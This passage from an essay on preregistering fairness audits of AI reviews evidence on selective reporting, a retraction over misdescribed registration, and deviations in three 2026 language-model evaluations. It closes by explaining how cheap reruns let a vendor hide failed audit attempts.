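| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

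Some deviations were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and reported it. Other deviations could easily affect a result. Twelve studies used exclusion rules that were not in their plans, and only four of them fully disclosed this.

The figures probably understate the problem, because Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt wherever a plan was vague. Wording also got in their way. A plan might mention "racial prejudice" and the article "racial bias", and the raters had to work out whether these were the same variable. An auditor can spare readers this trouble by using exactly the same names in the plan and the report, and by listing every registered criterion beside its result. (Claesen and colleagues had not registered their own study, which they describe as exploratory.)

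These were early adopters, and few people at the time had experience of writing a plan. An undisclosed deviation also does not prove a bad motive. But a badge that certifies only that a plan exists can mislead readers who assume someone has compared the plan with the paper.

### Whether registered studies report less selectively

If registration discourages selective reporting, registered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes three earlier comparisons in psychology. In one, 64 percent of results in registered publications were positive, compared with 79 percent in unregistered ones, and the median effects were 0.16 and 0.36. In another, the shares of positive results were 48 and 66 percent. The gap was widest, at 44 percent against 96, in the comparison whose registered group contained only registered reports.

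Once reviewers have approved the plan for a registered report, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Part of the gap may therefore reflect negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. *Preregistration in practice* also compared 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects among the registered studies.

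Economists have looked for signs of selective reporting in published test statistics. When researchers keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result, too many published results are only just significant. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. They concluded that registration often came without an analysis plan, or with one too vague to restrict what researchers did once they had the data.

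Brodeur and Cook report in a working paper that statistics from registered and unregistered studies were distributed similarly, but that studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Researchers chose whether to write a complete plan, so part of the difference may be that careful researchers are more likely to write one. Still, this is the result one would expect if a plan restrains researchers only by ruling out particular analyses.

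These studies suggest that a fairness auditor should expect little benefit from date-stamping a vague plan. They measure how researchers behave, so they don't settle the dispute over whether the timing of a criterion affects the evidence.

### A retraction over what had been registered

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by John Protzko and colleagues. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments. They reported that 86 percent of the replications succeeded and credited this to practices including large samples and preregistration.

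The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues had written that the analyses behind the claim in its title were registered, but only the individual experiments had registered plans. In its retraction notice, the journal also said that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, argued from the project's archived documents that it had set out to study a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment. Protzko and colleagues accepted that their statement about registration was wrong, called it an honest mistake, and disputed some of the other concerns.

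The authors included prominent advocates of registration, so inexperience does not explain the error. A large project can accumulate dozens of plans, and researchers can easily assume that one of them covers the summary analysis. An auditor could make the same mistake by registering a test for each of ten models and then announcing an unregistered average across all ten. The authors' error was discovered only because two people read the archive.

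### Registered AI evaluations from 2026

*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found 192 papers with a link to a plan or a registration code in six journals from 2011 to 2022, and estimated their share at about 2.23 percent. A comparable figure for fairness audits would be harder to produce, because companies commission audits that never appear in a journal.

Three AI evaluations from 2026 disclose their deviations in enough detail for a reader to use. They are not a representative sample, and a study that concealed its deviations would appear to have followed its plan more closely than these three did.

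#### Medical advice for patients and doctors

*IatroBench*, by the physician David Gringras, tests what six language models leave out of medical advice. It includes 22 pairs of similar cases, one presented by a patient and the other by a doctor. This design resembles a fairness audit that varies profession instead of gender, but every pair also differs in wording and in at least one clinical detail.

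The first hypothesis was that every model leaves out important information. A score from 0 to 4 measured the harm from omissions in each reply, and the test was whether each model's median score was above 0.5. All six models meet this condition in the published analysis. Five meet it in the registered analysis, while GPT-5.2 does not, with a p-value of 0.08.

GPT-5.2 sometimes returned a blank reply. The plan excluded blanks and averaged the scores for each case before testing, but the published analysis treated every reply separately and gave each blank the worst score, 4. The 18 blanks among GPT-5.2's 125 scores raised its average from 0.64 to 1.13.

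Gringras reports both results, so readers can choose between them. Excluding blank replies hides a real failure, because a blank reply doesn't help a patient. But in the main run, 85 of the 86 blanks had used the full 2,048-token output limit, so a higher limit might have produced an answer. The registered rule has the advantage that it was chosen before anyone saw which models returned blanks.

The second hypothesis was that models withhold more from patients than from doctors. The plan was to test each model separately, and the effect was significant in three of the five after correction for multiple tests. The headline result (p = 0.003) comes from a test on all five models together, which was not in the plan. Readers who want only the registered evidence can ignore that result and rely on the separate tests.

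Gringras also did not run one of the planned checks, and this deviation is harder to correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies, including its own, and found a gap of 0.65 between its answers to patients and to doctors. When a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the scoring, the gap for Opus was 0.06. Gringras had planned to compare Opus's scores with those of physicians and to revise Opus's scoring instructions if they agreed too little. Instead, the physicians checked Gemini's scores, and only seven of the 100 replies they read also had a score from Opus. On those seven, Opus gave an average of 1.43, while the two physicians gave 0.14 and 0.00. Opus was using a stricter scoring rule, so some difference was likely, but seven replies are too few to show how much of it was justified.

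Readers can therefore restore the registered analysis of the first hypothesis, but they can't supply the missing check. They also can't recalculate every result, because Gringras didn't keep the full records for 245 of the scores.

#### Language models as essay markers

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The study examined whether the models mark harshly, whether they mark consistently, and whether an overall impression of an essay affects the marks for separate skills (a halo effect). The essays had no demographic information, so the study could not test whether the models treated groups of students differently.

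Six predictions had confirmatory status when the plan was frozen.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Models differ in severity | Supported: their averages span 219 points on a 1,000-point scale |
| Correcting for severity changes which models agree best with people | No change larger than chance would produce |
| Models show a stronger halo effect than trained people | Barely supported, then reversed by a later check |
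| A model gives consistent marks when it repeats the task | Supported |
| Models are as accurate as a second trained marker | True for one of four sets of essays |
| An update changes a model's severity but not its agreement with people | Refuted: agreement changed in four of five comparisons |

The halo prediction required the models to exceed the human figure by more than 0.10, and they exceeded it by 0.116. But the plan compared models marking Portuguese essays with people marking English ones. After seeing this result, Sunkavalli had the models mark the same English essays as the people. On those essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human markers.

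Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and admits that perhaps nobody would have commissioned the extra check if the prediction had failed. That admission is useful to readers because checking only the results one doubts is another form of selection. Here, the check contradicted the study's prediction, which makes the check's result easier to believe.

The accuracy prediction omitted how many of the four sets the models had to match a second marker on. Under a lenient reading, a match on one set could count as support, but Sunkavalli disclosed both readings and adopted the stricter one.

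Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study. Sunkavalli had been sending every model the same 12 essays at intervals to detect changes, and Sonnet 4 answered none of the 12 after the Portuguese essays were finished. The plan did not allow substituting models in the version comparisons, so Sunkavalli kept Sonnet 4's Portuguese results, reported no English ones, and gave the findings on updates with and without it. All five updates changed severity, or all four without Sonnet 4, so excluding the incomplete data barely changes the result.

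The record is weakest on when the plan was written. Sunkavalli uploaded the plan to OSF on August 28, 2026, after collecting the data. The evidence that the plan came first is an entry in Sunkavalli's own version history, and the paper acknowledges that nobody else confirmed the entry's date.

#### An audit of an audit

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a way to check benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to test models. The auditor edits the questions and sees whether a model's score changes when it should. They tried the method with two small models and five benchmarks, two of which, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, concern social stereotypes. They registered the plan on April 19, 2026, and amended it three days later.

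The project's software had several errors. On CrowS-Pairs, a model chooses between a more stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. The original software counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct, so one model's score of 99 percent looked like excellent fairness when the model had chosen the stereotype almost every time. The team introduced another error while repairing an earlier one. The completed repairs changed the verdicts for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, which would have stayed wrong if the team had kept the original code to follow its plan.

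Li and colleagues list seven deviations, two of which change how a reader should interpret the results. They found two of the errors after registering, so they label every later analysis exploratory. They also dropped a planned check by human raters, which was meant to show whether their main measure captured what its name described. Their plan was to rename the measure from "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to the more modest "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" if the check didn't happen, and they did. An auditor can likewise write down in advance which claim to withdraw if a particular check isn't carried out.

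None of the ten combinations could receive a confirmatory verdict, because two of the six checks the team required for that verdict were not yet in place. The team is withholding the plan and code until after blind review, so readers have its summary of the amendment but can't compare the two versions of the plan.

### Sound records of a poor test

An auditor can follow a plan exactly and still apply the wrong criterion. The main measure in *Auditing the Audit* is an example. It divides the effect of a meaningful edit by the effect of a superficial one:

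Ratio = (change after a meaningful edit) / max(change after reformatting, change after rewording, 0.01)

On most benchmarks, a high ratio is a good sign because it means the model responds more to a question's meaning than to its appearance. On BBQ, the meaningful edit swaps one social group for another, and a fair model should give the same answer, so its ratio would be zero. One of the two models did score zero, but it answered only 34 percent of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give 33 percent. The ratio can't distinguish a fair model from one that is guessing, and registering it earlier would not have changed that. The triage audit's 5 percent noise threshold had a similar weakness. The auditors fixed it in advance, but some models probably exceed it by chance.

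A reviewer could have caught either problem by reading the plan before the first run, so it is worth asking someone who knows the measure to spend an hour reviewing the plan.

A registered plan also does not prove that it was the only one, and extra plans can cause confusion even when nobody is hiding them. For two of the psychology studies, Claesen and colleagues found so many versions and partial updates that they could not reconstruct the final plan. An audit report should therefore identify one registration and list every other plan filed for the same system.

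No pre-registered plan protects an auditor from a company that supplies unrepresentative data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this risk with faults found in data that a platform had given to outside researchers.

### Rigidity, cost and cheap reruns

*Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, found that 54 percent of those who had never registered a study were concerned about low flexibility, and 47 percent thought they might need to change the design after registration and would not be able to. About 45 percent feared that departing from the plan would make their study less credible.

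Amending the registration can address the first worry, as happened in two of the three AI evaluations. The worry about credibility is better founded, since 17 percent of the psychologists with experience of registration said they had run into this problem. The small survey of journal editors mentioned earlier was more reassuring about deviations that authors explain. If reviewers punish honest disclosure, researchers will disclose less. A client who commissions an audit can reduce the pressure to hide changes by agreeing beforehand that a documented amendment will not breach the contract.

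Registration also takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which registration increased stress and lengthened projects, although the researchers who had tried it still recommended it. For a small audit of a language model, writing the plan may take longer than running the test. But the auditor would have to do much of that work anyway, such as choosing the groups, defining an unreadable reply and calculating the sample size. The case for registering is much stronger when someone will use the result to approve or reject a system than when the auditor is only exploring and will say so.

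Low running costs make registration more important, because they also make it easy to hide failed attempts. Nobody can quietly repeat an $84 million heart trial, but Sunkavalli's 110,571 requests cost about $460. That would pay for the $30 warehouse audit 15 times. Suppose the warehouse model's true gap is exactly at the 5-point margin, so that each audit has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that the gap is smaller. If the vendor runs 15 audits with new applications each time, the chance that at least one gives the desired result is

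1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

The vendor could publish that audit with its prompts, code and raw replies, and everything in it would be genuine. A plan dated before the successful run would not reveal the other 14 attempts, because the vendor could have filed a separate plan before each one.

Auditors can guard against this by making the attempts visible or impossible. An auditor can send all requests through one account and give the client the provider's complete bill, so the client could see that 22,500 replies were generated when the report mentions 1,500. This works only if there is no second account. If an outside auditor writes the test applications and keeps them secret until the run, the vendor cannot rehearse on them. For claims about language models in general, registering hypotheses for the next model is a stronger safeguard, because nobody can run a failed attempt on a model that has not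 been released.
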